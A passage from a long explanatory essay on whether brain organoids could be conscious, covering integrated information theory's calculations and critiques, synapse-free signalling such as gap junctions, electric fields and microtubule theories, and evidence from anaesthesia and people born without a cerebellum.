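Albantakis and colleagues give the example of someone waking up in a bedroom, who has a single experience of the whole room rather than separate experiences of its left and right sides. The corresponding postulate is that dividing the physical basis of the experience into any two parts would reduce its causal power.

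A "unit" here is anything that can affect other things and be affected by them, such as a neuron, a molecule or a whole brain region. The theory claims that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects in a set of units that meets all the postulates.

### How the theory measures integration

IIT 4.0 uses system integrated information, written $\varphi_s$, to determine which sets of units are conscious. It uses structured information, written $\Phi$, to measure how much consciousness such a set has.

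To find $\varphi_s$, one begins with the system's current state $s$ and works out which next state $s'$ it favours most strongly. One then "cuts" some of the connections by replacing their signals with random noise, and checks how much less probable $s'$ becomes. For a given cut $\theta$, the loss is

$$\varphi_e = p(s' \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s)}{p^{\theta}(s' \mid s)}$$

where $p$ is the probability with the system intact and $p^{\theta}$ the probability after the cut. A similar formula measures the loss for past states, and the smaller of the two results counts. The theory's unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit.

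To find a system's weakest link, one divides the loss from each cut by the largest loss that a cut of that kind could cause in any system, which equals the number of possible connections the cut severs. The weakest link is the cut with the lowest ratio, and $\varphi_s$ is the loss from that cut before division. If several cuts tie for the lowest ratio, the rule selects the one with the largest loss before division.

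### Two units that copy each other

An example circuit has two units, A and B, that can each be on (1) or off (0). At every step, each unit takes on the other's previous state. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) analyses this circuit.

```
Intact pair:     A <---> B

One link cut:    A ----> B
```

Suppose A is on and B is off. In the next state, A is certain to be off and B on. If noise replaced both links, all four possible next states would be equally likely.

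| Connection cut | Probability of "A off, B on" | Loss | Loss per possible connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 | log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 ibit | 1 |
| B to A | 1/2 | 1 ibit | 1 |
| Both | 1/4 | log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 ibits | 1 |

The three cuts tie, so the largest loss counts. The calculation for past states gives the same numbers, so $\varphi_s$ is 2 ibits. Neither unit alone has any integrated information, because neither directly affects its own next state.

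$\Phi$ is the sum of the contributions from distinctions and relations. A alone determines B's next state and reveals its previous one, which is a distinction worth 1 ibit. B does the same for A, giving a second distinction of 1 ibit. Each distinction's cause and effect also concern the same unit in the same state. This overlap is a relation, worth 1 ibit here. The two distinctions and two relations give a $\Phi$ of 4 ibits.

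If we now remove the link from B to A and let A switch on and off at random, B still copies A perfectly. But B has no effect on A, so a cut that blocks B's output changes no probability. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 1, so the logarithm and $\varphi_s$ are both 0, which means that, on this theory, the two units no longer form a single thing.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) have since changed the formula in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*. They argue that a perfectly predictable system has no alternative states, so its causes make no real difference. Their revision caps $\varphi_s$ at $-\log_2 p(s' \mid s)$, which is zero when the next state is certain, so the perfect pair's $\varphi_s$ falls from 2 to 0. If each unit copies correctly 90% of the time, the probability of the favoured state is 0.81 and $\varphi_s$ is about 0.30 ibits. The maximum, about 0.75 ibits, occurs when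 each unit copies correctly about 77% of the time. Living tissue meets the new requirement that the next state be uncertain, because its synapses are unreliable.

### Why a one-way chain scores zero

The result for the cut pair extends to every feedforward network. Every such network has a last neuron, which sends nothing to the others, so blocking its outputs to them makes no difference, and $\varphi_s$ is 0. The same is true of any smaller group within the network, because every group has a last member. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, explain that the theory cuts inputs and outputs separately because a unit that only receives input from the system isn't part of it.

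The amount of computation doesn't matter. Albantakis and colleagues compare three circuits of three units that each count eight coins and then open a gate. They pass through equivalent sequences of states and behave identically. But their internal wiring differs, so one has a $\Phi$ of 21.01 ibits and another 3.64. In the third, one unit sends signals to the other two and gets none back, so the circuit as a whole has a $\varphi_s$ of 0.

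More loops don't guarantee a high $\Phi$ either. In the paper's examples, six units in a ring, each copying the one before, have a $\Phi$ of only 7.65 ibits, while six units in a lattice, with different functions and partly shared inputs, have a $\Phi$ of 6,747 ibits. Albantakis and colleagues think that much of the back of the cortex resembles such a lattice, so they expect human consciousness to be located there. The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cortex, but it is highly modular, so they think it contributes nothing to consciousness.

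### Only the maximum counts

Many overlapping sets of neurons in a brain have some integrated information, such as the visual cortex, its left half, and the visual cortex plus one neuron from elsewhere. Without a further rule, one brain would contain an enormous number of conscious subjects. The exclusion postulate prevents this by allowing only the set with the highest $\varphi_s$ among overlapping sets to be conscious. The theory calls this set a complex. Sets that don't overlap can each be a complex.

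This matters for tissue made of weakly joined clusters. Marshall and colleagues find that when a network of four units has no weak point in its connections, its integrated information is 48.1% of what it would be if cutting the network destroyed all its power to determine its own state. When the four units form two tight pairs with weak links between them, the figure is 21.2%, because a cut between the pairs does relatively little damage. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of six units in three tight pairs, with weak links between the pairs, that breaks up into three separate complexes, each with a low $\Phi$.

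An organoid with several active clusters could similarly contain several tiny subjects rather than one larger one. If the clusters are loosely organised, they could break up further into subjects too small to matter. This could happen even if the clusters cooperate. In another example, a network of six units is well integrated, but four of its units are slightly more integrated than the whole, so the larger set is not conscious. Chow's three connected organoids might likewise respond as a network and still be three or more complexes.

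In principle, exclusion also determines whether an organoid transplanted into a rat would be part of the rat's experience or have its own. If the graft and the rat's cortex together form the maximum, the graft is part of the rat's experience. If the connections between them are weak, the graft could be a separate subject even though signals cross in both directions. On this theory, no neuron could belong to both subjects at once.

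### Silent neurons

In the example of the two copying units, B contributed as much as A even though it was off, because A's next state would have been different if B had been on.

Albantakis and colleagues distinguish between an inactive unit, which is off but could have been on, and an inactivated one, which has been forced to stay off. In their five-unit network, $\Phi$ is 10.79 ibits when all the units are working and a particular one is on. $\Phi$ is somewhat higher when that unit is inactive. When it is inactivated, the complex shrinks to the other four units and $\Phi$ falls to 3.31. A brain with working connections and very little activity could therefore be conscious, perhaps with an experience of empty space. A thousand neurons that fire frequently but don't affect one another would have no joint experience.

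This is one of the theory's strangest predictions and one of its more testable. Researchers are testing it in an experiment, according to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025). If it is right, spike recordings are the wrong evidence for deciding whether an organoid is conscious. The organoids that Quadrato and colleagues found silent at four months might be conscious if their neurons could have responded to one another. Drugs that block the receptors, however, would remove the connections' causal power and should reduce integrated information.

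### What follows for organoids

*Brain Organoid Computing* (2025), an engineering overview, concludes that organoids are "at least somewhat conscious" under IIT. This is probably a correct reading of the theory, since the bursts in single organoids suggest recurrent excitation, and any recurrent cluster may have some integrated information. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds because, as Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory*, every piece of matter belongs to some conscious set of units under IIT. Nearly all of these sets are what Tononi calls "ontological dust", with almost no content. The conclusion leaves open the more interesting question of whether an organoid contains a set with more content than that.

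There are reasons to expect an organoid's $\Phi$ to be low compared with a cortex's. High values require units with specialised roles, and the organoids that Bhaduri and colleagues studied lacked most of the finer cell types. When many units respond to the same inputs in the same way, the current state gives little information about which past state produced it, which lowers $\Phi$. Network-wide bursts may also indicate low $\Phi$. Albantakis attributes the loss of consciousness in deep sleep to neurons becoming bistable, flipping between two states, and the loss in seizures to neurons being too saturated to respond to one another. An organoid that alternates between near silence and bursts involving almost every neuron looks more like these conditions than like wakefulness.

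None of this is a measurement, and at present nobody can make one. One obstacle is the amount of computation. The number of steps needed to find the weakest cut among $n$ units grows like $n!$, according to *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026). The factorial is about 3.6 million for 10 units and more than $10^{18}$ for 20. One must also repeat the search for every subset of the units. The 131 units that Sharf and colleagues identified in one slice have about $3 \times 10^{39}$ subsets, and those units were only a small sample of the slice's neurons.

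Barrett and colleagues argue that $\Phi$ isn't well defined for real tissue, so a faster computer wouldn't be enough to calculate it. The formula assumes that the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one, but in brains described at the usual scales, earlier states matter too. The theory also requires searching over every way of dividing the tissue into units and time into steps, and nobody has worked out how to do this. Researchers have computed $\Phi$ only for toy networks. In patients, they measure proxies, which relate to $\Phi$ roughly as GDP relates to standard of living.

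IIT gives synapses no special status. Two neurons joined by an electrical synapse could meet its requirements, and so could heart muscle cells, which pass current to their neighbours through gap junctions. If IIT is true, the first premise of the argument about organoids is false as stated. Consciousness would instead require units that affect one another in loops, which organoids almost certainly contain.

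### The unfolding argument

The best-known objection to the theory comes from Adrien Doerig and colleagues, who published it in 2019. One can replace any network that has loops with a feedforward network that behaves in the same way, by making a fresh copy of the units for each step in time:

```
Loop:              A <---> B

Unfolded copy:     A1 ---> B2 ---> A3
                   B1 ---> A2 ---> B3
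```

The numbers are time steps. The unfolded network needs more units, but it gives the same outputs for the same inputs for as many steps as it has layers. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that a system with a $\Phi$ of zero can therefore exactly reproduce the outputs of a system with feedback and a positive $\Phi$.

This is a problem because scientists find out about other people's experiences from what they say and do. An unfolded copy of a person's brain would give the same reports as the original. If scientists believed the copy's reports of seeing things, they would have to conclude that IIT is false, because IIT implies that the copy sees nothing. If they didn't believe them, it is unclear why they should trust the original person's reports, on which all the evidence for the theory depends. The argument is also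 a problem for recurrent processing theory, if that theory holds that feedback matters apart from what it enables a brain to do.

Tononi's group accepts that the two networks would behave alike but denies that they would have the same experience. Albantakis holds that we can validate a theory of consciousness only in our own case and in healthy adults who can report their experiences, and that we may extend it to other systems if it explains those cases well. Critics were not persuaded. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) cites replies to the unfolding argument and a rejoinder, "First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument".

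The reply works reasonably well for human brains, because they all have loops and researchers can legitimately study how people's reports change when the loops stop working. It is weaker for systems that can't report anything, such as organoids, because extending the theory to them relies entirely on how good an explanation it is.

### Grids, axioms and accusations of pseudoscience

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different problem in 2014. A simple two-dimensional grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, has a $\Phi$ that grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even if every gate is off. The theory therefore implies that a large enough grid would be more conscious than any human.

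Barrett and colleagues reply that a high $\Phi$ shouldn't count as "more consciousness" in every sense. The inactive grid's state never changes, so its experience wouldn't change, and its uniform structure would correspond to an empty space. This makes the implication less absurd, but the theory still implies that the grid experiences something. The 2025 revision helps a little, since a grid of perfectly reliable gates now has a $\varphi_s$ of zero. But real gates occasionally fail, so an actual grid could still qualify as conscious.

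If the reply is right and $\Phi$ doesn't measure how rich or intense an experience is, then even a precise value for an organoid wouldn't show whether anyone should worry about the organoid. Barrett and colleagues doubt that the theory can capture the capacity for suffering at all.

Other critics question the axioms. The philosopher Tim Bayne, who wrote *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* with Croxford, challenged the axiomatic approach in 2018. Barrett and colleagues defend most of the axioms but concede that exclusion isn't obvious from introspection. Exclusion also implies that an organoid that was a subject by itself could cease to be one because someone connected it to a larger network, even if nothing inside it had changed. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this contradicts intrinsicality. Barrett and colleagues answer that experience can exist "for itself" and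 still depend on its surroundings.

The step from axioms to formulas is weaker than the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues call it an inference to a good explanation, which is less than a proof. The axioms stayed the same between 2022 and 2025, but the $\varphi_s$ of two perfect copiers went from 2 ibits to 0. The axioms evidently allow more than one formula, and the formulas give different results for which systems are conscious.

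These doubts became a public quarrel in 2023. The first results of the Cogitate experiment received wide coverage that June, and in an open letter published on 16 September, 124 scientists and philosophers called IIT pseudoscience, as The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* reports. According to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, the signatories feared that the theory would distort clinical and ethical decisions, and their critics feared that the accusation would damage the whole field.

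The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, when IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) and many co-signatories argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assessed the charge in the same journal and looked for lessons for the field, and Tononi's group published its own reply. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) had already made a narrower version of the critics' point, arguing that once someone accepts $\Phi$ as the right translation of the axioms, no experimental result can disprove the theory, because the theory determines how to interpret the result.

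By October 2026, some of the impatience with integrated information theory had extended to its rivals. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports on a paper in *Neuron* in which Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen conclude that grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth.

Calling integrated information theory (IIT) pseudoscience seems too harsh, because it has led to useful measurements and risky predictions, some of which failed in the Cogitate experiment. But its testable predictions concern human brains. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "weak" IIT, the search for measures that track consciousness in particular experiments, from "strong" IIT, the claim that experience is identical to causal structure everywhere. Nearly all the favourable evidence supports the weak version as well as it supports the strong one, and only the strong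 version implies anything about an organoid.

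## Could there be consciousness without synapses?

Consciousness could exist without synapses on theories other than integrated information theory. Theorists have proposed electric fields, quantum events inside cells, life itself and even matter in general as the basis of experience. Some unusual mice and sea animals also show that synapses are less essential to nervous systems than one might expect.

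### Synapses that never pass a signal

In 2000, researchers described mice bred without Munc18-1, a protein neurons need to release transmitter. The mice's synaptic vesicles released no transmitter at any point in development, yet their brains assembled normally, with layers, fibre pathways and junctions that looked like synapses under a microscope. Then neurons died throughout the brain, and the mice didn't survive birth.

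The deaths seemed to show that a brain can form connections without transmitter but needs it to keep them. Later work from the same line of research undermined this. Van Berkel, Koopmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dysregulation of Synaptic and Developmental Transcriptomic/Proteomic Profiles upon Depletion of MUNC18-1*, point out that neurons survive when they lack either of two other proteins that transmission requires. In a dish, neurons without Munc18-1 die before they have formed any synapses. They probably die because they need the protein for some other purpose, not because their synapses are silent.

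A less drastic experiment had a similar result for wiring. *Assembly of Excitatory Synapses in the Absence of Glutamatergic Neurotransmission* (Sando, Bushong and colleagues, 2017) describes neurons in the mouse hippocampus that developed with almost no release of glutamate. Some had smaller input branches or fewer contacts than normal, but the neurons had mostly connected to the right partners.

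So a brain can have the anatomy of a synaptic circuit without any signals passing through it. We can't tell from the Munc18-1 mice whether consciousness needs transmission, because an animal whose nerves release no transmitter can't move or otherwise show that it feels anything. But most people would guess that these mice felt nothing. If that is right, consciousness depends on signals getting through, and perhaps something other than a synapse could carry them.

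### Neurons fused into one cell

In the 1880s Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued, against Camillo Golgi, that the nervous system consists of separate cells rather than one continuous network. Electron microscopes later showed the gaps between neurons and settled the dispute in Cajal's favour. However, part of one animal's nervous system is apparently a continuous network, as Golgi thought.

Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution*, reconstructed neurons from a young comb jelly, a transparent sea animal that swims by beating rows of tiny hairs. Five of these neurons belonged to a net under the animal's skin. They shared a single continuous membrane, and the researchers found no chemical or electrical synapses between them.

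```
Separate neurons:   ( nucleus A ) --synapse--> ( nucleus B )

Fused net:          ( nucleus A ============== nucleus B )
```

As a check, the researchers injected a dye that spreads through membranes into one cell of a two-cell embryo. As expected, the dye coloured only half of the resulting animal's body, except in the nerve net, where it coloured neurons on both sides.

The comb jelly still uses synapses elsewhere. Sensory cells have synapses on the net, and the net has synapses on the cells that beat the hairs. *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* (Jokura, Jasek and colleagues, 2026) describes a second type of fused neuron, found in the gravity-sensing organ, that forms many synapses, including some on itself. It's also unclear whether the original finding applies to adults. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* notes that the animals studied had only just hatched and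 had a few dozen neurons.

Nobody has yet recorded how signals travel through the fused net. Its neurons have the ion channels needed to produce spikes, but they also contain vesicles of neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can diffuse to other cells. Burkhardt and colleagues suggest that the net could work partly like a gland.

*Hydra*, a freshwater relative of jellyfish, is a similar case, but without fused neurons. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) describes a complete reconstruction of the nerve net in its inner layer, which had 20 neurons and no chemical synapses. Neighbouring neurons touch through interlocking protrusions that probably contain gap junctions, and the net seems to control muscle cells by releasing chemicals that diffuse to them. This net drives slow contractions during feeding, while the fast contractions of *Hydra*'s body depend on a different net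 that has synapses.

The comparison suggests that chemical synapses are useful because they let a signal reach one particular cell quickly and can turn a spike in one neuron into inhibition of the next. A fused membrane or a diffusing chemical is worse at both. Still, these animals show that neurons can coordinate a body without synapses between them. There is no good evidence that a comb jelly or a *Hydra* is conscious, so neither is a counterexample to the first premise.

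### How strong are electrical synapses?

Electrical synapses are the obvious replacement in a human brain, since it already has them. Physiologists usually measure their strength with the coupling coefficient, the fraction of a steady voltage change in one neuron that appears in its neighbour:

$$cc = \frac{\Delta V_2}{\Delta V_1}$$

Haas (2015), in *A new measure for the strength of electrical synapses*, gives average coupling coefficients ranging from below 0.05 in the hippocampus to 0.1–0.15 in the cortex. With a coefficient of 0.15, a 10-millivolt change in one cell produces a 1.5-millivolt change in the other. Spikes pass less well than steady changes because they are brief.

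Haas tested how this affects firing by recording from pairs of coupled neurons in slices of rat thalamus. She injected just enough current into one neuron to make it fire, which took 56 milliseconds on average. When she made its neighbour fire first, the delay fell by 29.5%, or about 16.5 milliseconds. In the same test on a typical chemical synapse between two cortical neurons, the delay fell by only 1.4 milliseconds. This comparison shows that electrical synapses aren't weak, although it rests on a single pair of cortical cells, and a cortical neuron has far more chemical synapses than electrical ones.

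According to *The Current Status of Somatostatin-Interneurons in Inhibitory Control of Brain Function*, gap junctions (electrical synapses) join inhibitory interneurons of the same type, but electrical coupling between pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, is extremely rare. If every chemical synapse in an adult cortex stopped working, most of its excitatory neurons would therefore be disconnected. Electrical synapses matter more in early development, while chemical synapses are still forming, so a young organoid with few chemical synapses might contain more coupled neurons than a synapse count suggests.

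### Signals through the space between neurons

Neurons can also affect each other without touching. Currents that flow in and out of active neurons pass through the fluid around them and create an electric field, which slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons. Physiologists call this ephaptic coupling.

The effect on any one neuron is small. Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, found that fields shifted the voltage of resting rat neurons by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a neuron typically needs a rise of 15 or 20 millivolts to fire. But a very small shift can make a neuron fire if it is already close to firing, and the fields strongly influenced when spikes occurred, especially if the fields varied slowly. *The goo that binds us*, a 2026 paper that favours a large role for fields, puts the shift in spike timing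 at 1 to 3 milliseconds for fields of 1 to 5 millivolts per millimetre.

The effects of electric fields are hard to separate from those of synapses because active tissue normally has both. In *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021) separated them by cutting slices of visual cortex completely in two and leaving the halves pressed together. Each half continued to produce its own slow waves, roughly one every four seconds. When the researchers triggered a wave in one half with a puff of glutamate, they detected a copy in the other half at 4.3% of the original size. A copy still appeared when they put a thin sheet of Teflon in the cut, so the glutamate hadn't simply leaked across.

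They then triggered waves in one half at a faster or slower rate. In 10 of 16 slices, the other half changed its rhythm in the same direction, usually after many seconds. When they turned one half upside down, so that its upper layers lay next to the other half's deep layers, the field still crossed the cut, but one half's rhythm no longer followed the other's. They tried this in only three slices, but the result makes physical sense because pyramidal neurons act like small dipoles, with a positive and a negative end, and a field affects them most when they line up with it.

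Other experiments have found waves that cross cuts in brain tissue. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) describes slow waves that jumped gaps of up to 0.4 millimetres. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* reports faster waves that crossed a severed slice of hippocampus at about 0.1 metres per second. An electric field spreads almost instantly, so the neurons' response to it seems to have limited the waves' speed.

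Both halves of Rebollo's slices had intact synapses, which generated the rhythm and amplified the field's tiny effect, so the results don't show that fields can replace synapses. In a conference abstract, Shifman and Lewis (2017) call field effects "nonspecific and diffuse", in contrast to synapses, and note that most researchers assume these effects play a negligible role. "Negligible" now looks too strong, but a field can't pick out one neuron among its neighbours as a synapse can.

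Organoids are unlikely to produce strong field effects. Their neurons point in many directions, so their fields partly cancel, and any layers they form are only roughly organized.

### Could the field itself be conscious?

Around 2000, the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden and the neuroscientist Susan Pockett independently made the bolder claim that conscious experience is the brain's electromagnetic field, or certain patterns in it. On this view, neurons matter because they produce the field. McFadden holds that the conscious field also affects neurons and so influences behaviour, but Pockett's theory doesn't require the field to influence behaviour.

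The best argument for these theories is that they explain why experience is unified. In Lamme's theory, the brain needs feedback to combine signals about an object's colour, shape and movement. An electromagnetic field combines contributions from all the neurons involved at every point in space, without any further mechanism. In *Fields or firings?*, Hunt and Jones add the evidence for ephaptic coupling, in which electric fields influence neurons' activity. This counters the old objection that the field is only a by-product.

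For a long time, the standard evidence against field theories was an experiment by Karl Lashley, who put gold foil and pins into the visual cortex of monkeys around 1950. The metal should have disturbed the field, but the monkeys could still see. Hunt and MacIver reply that the relevant fields extend through the whole tissue, so a few pieces of metal near the surface wouldn't have disrupted them. This seems a fair criticism of the experiment, but it isn't evidence that the field is conscious.

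A deeper problem is that the electromagnetic field unifies too much. It extends beyond the skull, and two people who stand next to each other are in the same field without sharing an experience. A field theory therefore needs a criterion for which patterns in the field belong to one subject. McFadden appeals to the information that a field carries, and Pockett to the field's shape across the layers of the cortex. But if the pattern determines what belongs to one subject, it is less clear why the pattern has to be in a field rather than in the activity of the neurons. The evidence for ephaptic coupling doesn't favor a field theory, because neurons could influence each other through fields even if consciousness lies in neural activity.

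Synapses would still matter a great deal in practice, because synaptic currents produce much of the brain's field. An organoid with few synapses would have a weak, disorganised field, and on Pockett's version of the theory it would also lack the layers that give a conscious field its shape. Non-neural tissue poses a problem for field theories. The heart produces a larger signal at the skin than the brain does, so field theorists must deny that a field's strength determines whether it is conscious. They usually answer that the heart's field repeats one simple pattern and carries very little information.

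### Quantum events in microtubules

Roger Penrose, a physicist, and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, place consciousness inside the neuron. Their theory, orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, concerns microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that stiffen a cell and serve as tracks for moving material around it. It makes three claims:

1. The proteins in microtubules can enter a superposition, a quantum condition in which they are in more than one state at once.
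2. The superposition can spread through many microtubules and, through gap junctions, into other neurons.
3. After a certain time gravity makes the superposition collapse into one definite state, and this collapse is a moment of experience.

The time to collapse is

$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $E_G$ is a gravitational energy that grows with the amount of protein in superposition and how far its mass is displaced. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, about the period of a fast brain rhythm, $E_G$ has to be about $4 \times 10^{-33}$ joules. With a tenth of that energy, the wait would be 250 milliseconds.

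Penrose's original motive came from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no fixed set of computational rules could prove, so understanding must involve physics that no computer can simulate. Most logicians reject this argument, partly because it assumes that mathematicians can know that their own reasoning is consistent.

In 2024, Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then exposed them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the righting reflex, which gets a tipped-over animal back on its feet. Hameroff has long suggested that isoflurane works partly by disturbing microtubules. If it does, a drug that protects them should delay the anaesthetic's effect.

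This was a real prediction, and the result matched it. But the experiment didn't measure any quantum state. Microtubules also carry supplies to synapses and affect how neurons grow and function, so the drug could have changed the rats' response to isoflurane through ordinary biology. The righting reflex also tests posture and movement, so a rat could lose it before or after it loses consciousness.

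The theory's biggest problem is that contact with warm, wet surroundings destroys quantum superpositions very quickly. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last about $10^{-13}$ seconds, which is 250 billion times too short for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated 10 to 100 microseconds, then argued that conditions inside the cell could protect the superposition for longer. Without that protection, even their estimate is at least 250 times too short, and nobody has demonstrated the protection in a living neuron.

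If Orch OR were true, counting synapses would be a poor way to assess an organoid, because its neurons have microtubules from the beginning and gap junctions could connect them. Liver cells also have microtubules and gap junctions, and plants and yeast have microtubules. Hameroff can reply that most cells have too little suitable protein for collapse to occur in a reasonable time, but then whether an organoid is conscious would depend on quantities that no one can measure.

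### Feeling in every cell

Arthur Reber, a psychologist, and František Baluška, a plant biologist, go further and argue that every living cell is sentient, a theory they call the cellular basis of consciousness. A bacterium detects chemicals, keeps a brief record of their concentration and swims towards food. Reber and Baluška think such abilities come with a very simple kind of feeling, from which animal minds evolved.

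Reber and Baluška place the start of consciousness at the origin of life, which is attractive because that was at least a major change. Anyone who thinks that consciousness began with nervous systems has to say how the first conscious animal differed from its parents, and any line between them seems arbitrary. Baluška has also studied how anaesthetics affect plants. Venus flytraps exposed to ether stop closing when touched, even though they have no neurons.

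However, known chemistry explains the bacterium's behaviour without assuming that it feels anything. A bacterium swims up a gradient because its receptors modify proteins that control its motor. The flytrap result has the same weakness, because ether can block electrical signals in a plant's membranes, which would stop the trap whether or not the plant had any experience.

On this theory, every cell in an organoid is sentient, with or without synapses, but so is every cell in a biopsy or a skin culture. The theory might be true, but it gives no reason to worry about organoids more than other living tissue. For that, we would need to know whether the organoid as a whole has an experience in addition to those of its cells, and the theory explains little about how cells join into a larger subject.

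### Panpsychism and the combination problem

Panpsychism has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It holds that a very basic form of consciousness is a feature of matter itself, so even an electron may have an extremely simple experience. Modern defenders such as Galen Strawson and Philip Goff don't usually think that tables are conscious.

Panpsychists use an argument that goes back to Bertrand Russell. Physics describes how an electron moves and what it attracts or repels, but not what an electron is apart from what it does. The only matter people know from the inside is their own brain, and they find experience there. Panpsychists suggest that the rest of matter has the same kind of inner nature, so they don't have to explain how experience could arise from ingredients that completely lack it.

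Panpsychists have to explain how tiny subjects combine into a larger one. In 1890, William James imagined giving each of twelve people one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, and however hard each thinks about their word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. If the minds of twelve people don't combine into another mind, it's hard to see why those of billions of particles would.

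Comb jellies present a stranger version of this puzzle. Jokura and Jékely describe how two injured animals can fuse into one, after which both halves contract in the same rhythm. If each animal was conscious before they fused, there might now be one subject or still two, and we can't tell which from their shared rhythm. Panpsychists have proposed many rules for combination, and integrated information theory adds that only the most integrated set of units counts as conscious, but no rule is generally accepted.

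Panpsychism therefore weakens the first premise less than it appears to. It implies that an organoid's particles have experience, but so do the particles of the plastic dish. Whether the organoid is a subject depends on how experiences combine, and a panpsychist could consistently hold that synapses combine the experiences of neurons into one. The premise would then be true of subjects like us, though not of experience in general.

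### What anaesthetics show

The best evidence that synapses matter to human consciousness is that most general anaesthetics, which make people unconscious, change synaptic transmission. Propofol, etomidate and isoflurane make GABA receptors respond more strongly, which increases inhibition. Ketamine and nitrous oxide mainly block a class of glutamate receptor, which reduces excitation. These drugs have many other effects, but propofol and etomidate are much less effective in mice bred with a change to a single amino acid in one GABA receptor. This shows that the synaptic effect of those two drugs helps cause anaesthesia.

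Propofol strengthens the effect of inhibitory synapses without removing synapses or stopping them working, so an anaesthetised person may be unconscious while still having trillions of functioning synapses. The drugs' effects show that human consciousness depends on a certain balance of synaptic activity, which is closer to level 3 or 4 of the scale than to level 1. They don't show that consciousness requires synapses, although they are often taken to.

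An unresponsive person may also still be conscious. People given ketamine often describe vivid, dreamlike experiences afterwards. In some studies, anaesthetists used a tight cuff to keep the muscle relaxant out of one forearm, and some patients who appeared fully anaesthetised squeezed a hand when asked.

Anaesthetics do not refute the rival theories either, because these mostly predict the same result. A drug that alters synaptic currents also alters the brain's electromagnetic field. Some anaesthetics bind to the protein in microtubules, and some close gap junctions at high doses. To test a field theory against a synaptic one, researchers would have to change the field without changing synaptic activity, or the reverse, and then ask people what they experienced. No one has found a clean way to do this.

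The evidence from anaesthesia, like the evidence for feedback, comes from brains that evolved to use synapses, so it can't show that a fused nerve net or other tissue is incapable of experience. It gives decent support to the narrower claim that human neural tissue needs synaptic signalling to be conscious, but organoids have synaptic signalling too. Propofol would probably quieten an organoid's bursts, which would show only that its GABA receptors work.

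## How much circuitry do developing and damaged brains need?

Brains that developed without one of their usual parts, or lost it to injury or surgery, help narrow down what consciousness needs besides working synapses.

### Living without a cerebellum

The cerebellum lies under the back of the cortex and helps to coordinate movement. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, say it contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or about four fifths. For the question of consciousness, that share matters more than the total, which is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the figure of 86 billion to a study of four male brains, which is compatible with an average from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five female brains by the same method suggests 61 to 73 billion.

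People can live without a cerebellum. In *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2014) describe a 24-year-old woman who came to hospital with dizziness and nausea, and whose scans showed no trace of one. She first stood unaided at four and walked at seven, and nobody could understand her speech until she was six. She still had an unsteady gait and a mild mental impairment, but she was married with a daughter, and her doctors, quoted in Gizmodo, found her cooperative, fully oriented and able to understand words. There is no reason to doubt that she was conscious.

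Her case is unusually clear. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polymicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* reports that most people with this condition have small remnants of a cerebellum, and some die early. As her brain developed, other parts might have taken over work the cerebellum normally does. That explanation is less convincing for adults who lose most of their cerebellum to a stroke or other injury. Tononi and Koch note that these patients have slurred speech and clumsy movements but don't complain of loss of consciousness.

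The cerebellum has plenty of structure. It has layers, inhibition and a huge number of synapses, so it reaches level 3 of the scale. It differs from the cortex in how activity travels through it:

```
Cortex:        input ---> A <---> B <---> C      (all excite one another)

Cerebellum:    input 1 ---> patch 1 ---> output 1
               input 2 ---> patch 2 ---> output 2
               input 3 ---> patch 3 ---> output 3
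```

*An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi's original 2004 paper, points out that patches of the cerebellum tend to become active independently, with little interaction between distant ones. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia* adds that feedback within the cerebellum is only inhibitory. In the simple model of ignition, where a group of neurons acts on itself with strength $w$, inhibitory feedback makes $w$ negative. Activity in the cerebellum therefore dies away when the input stops, whereas activity in the cortex can sustain itself.

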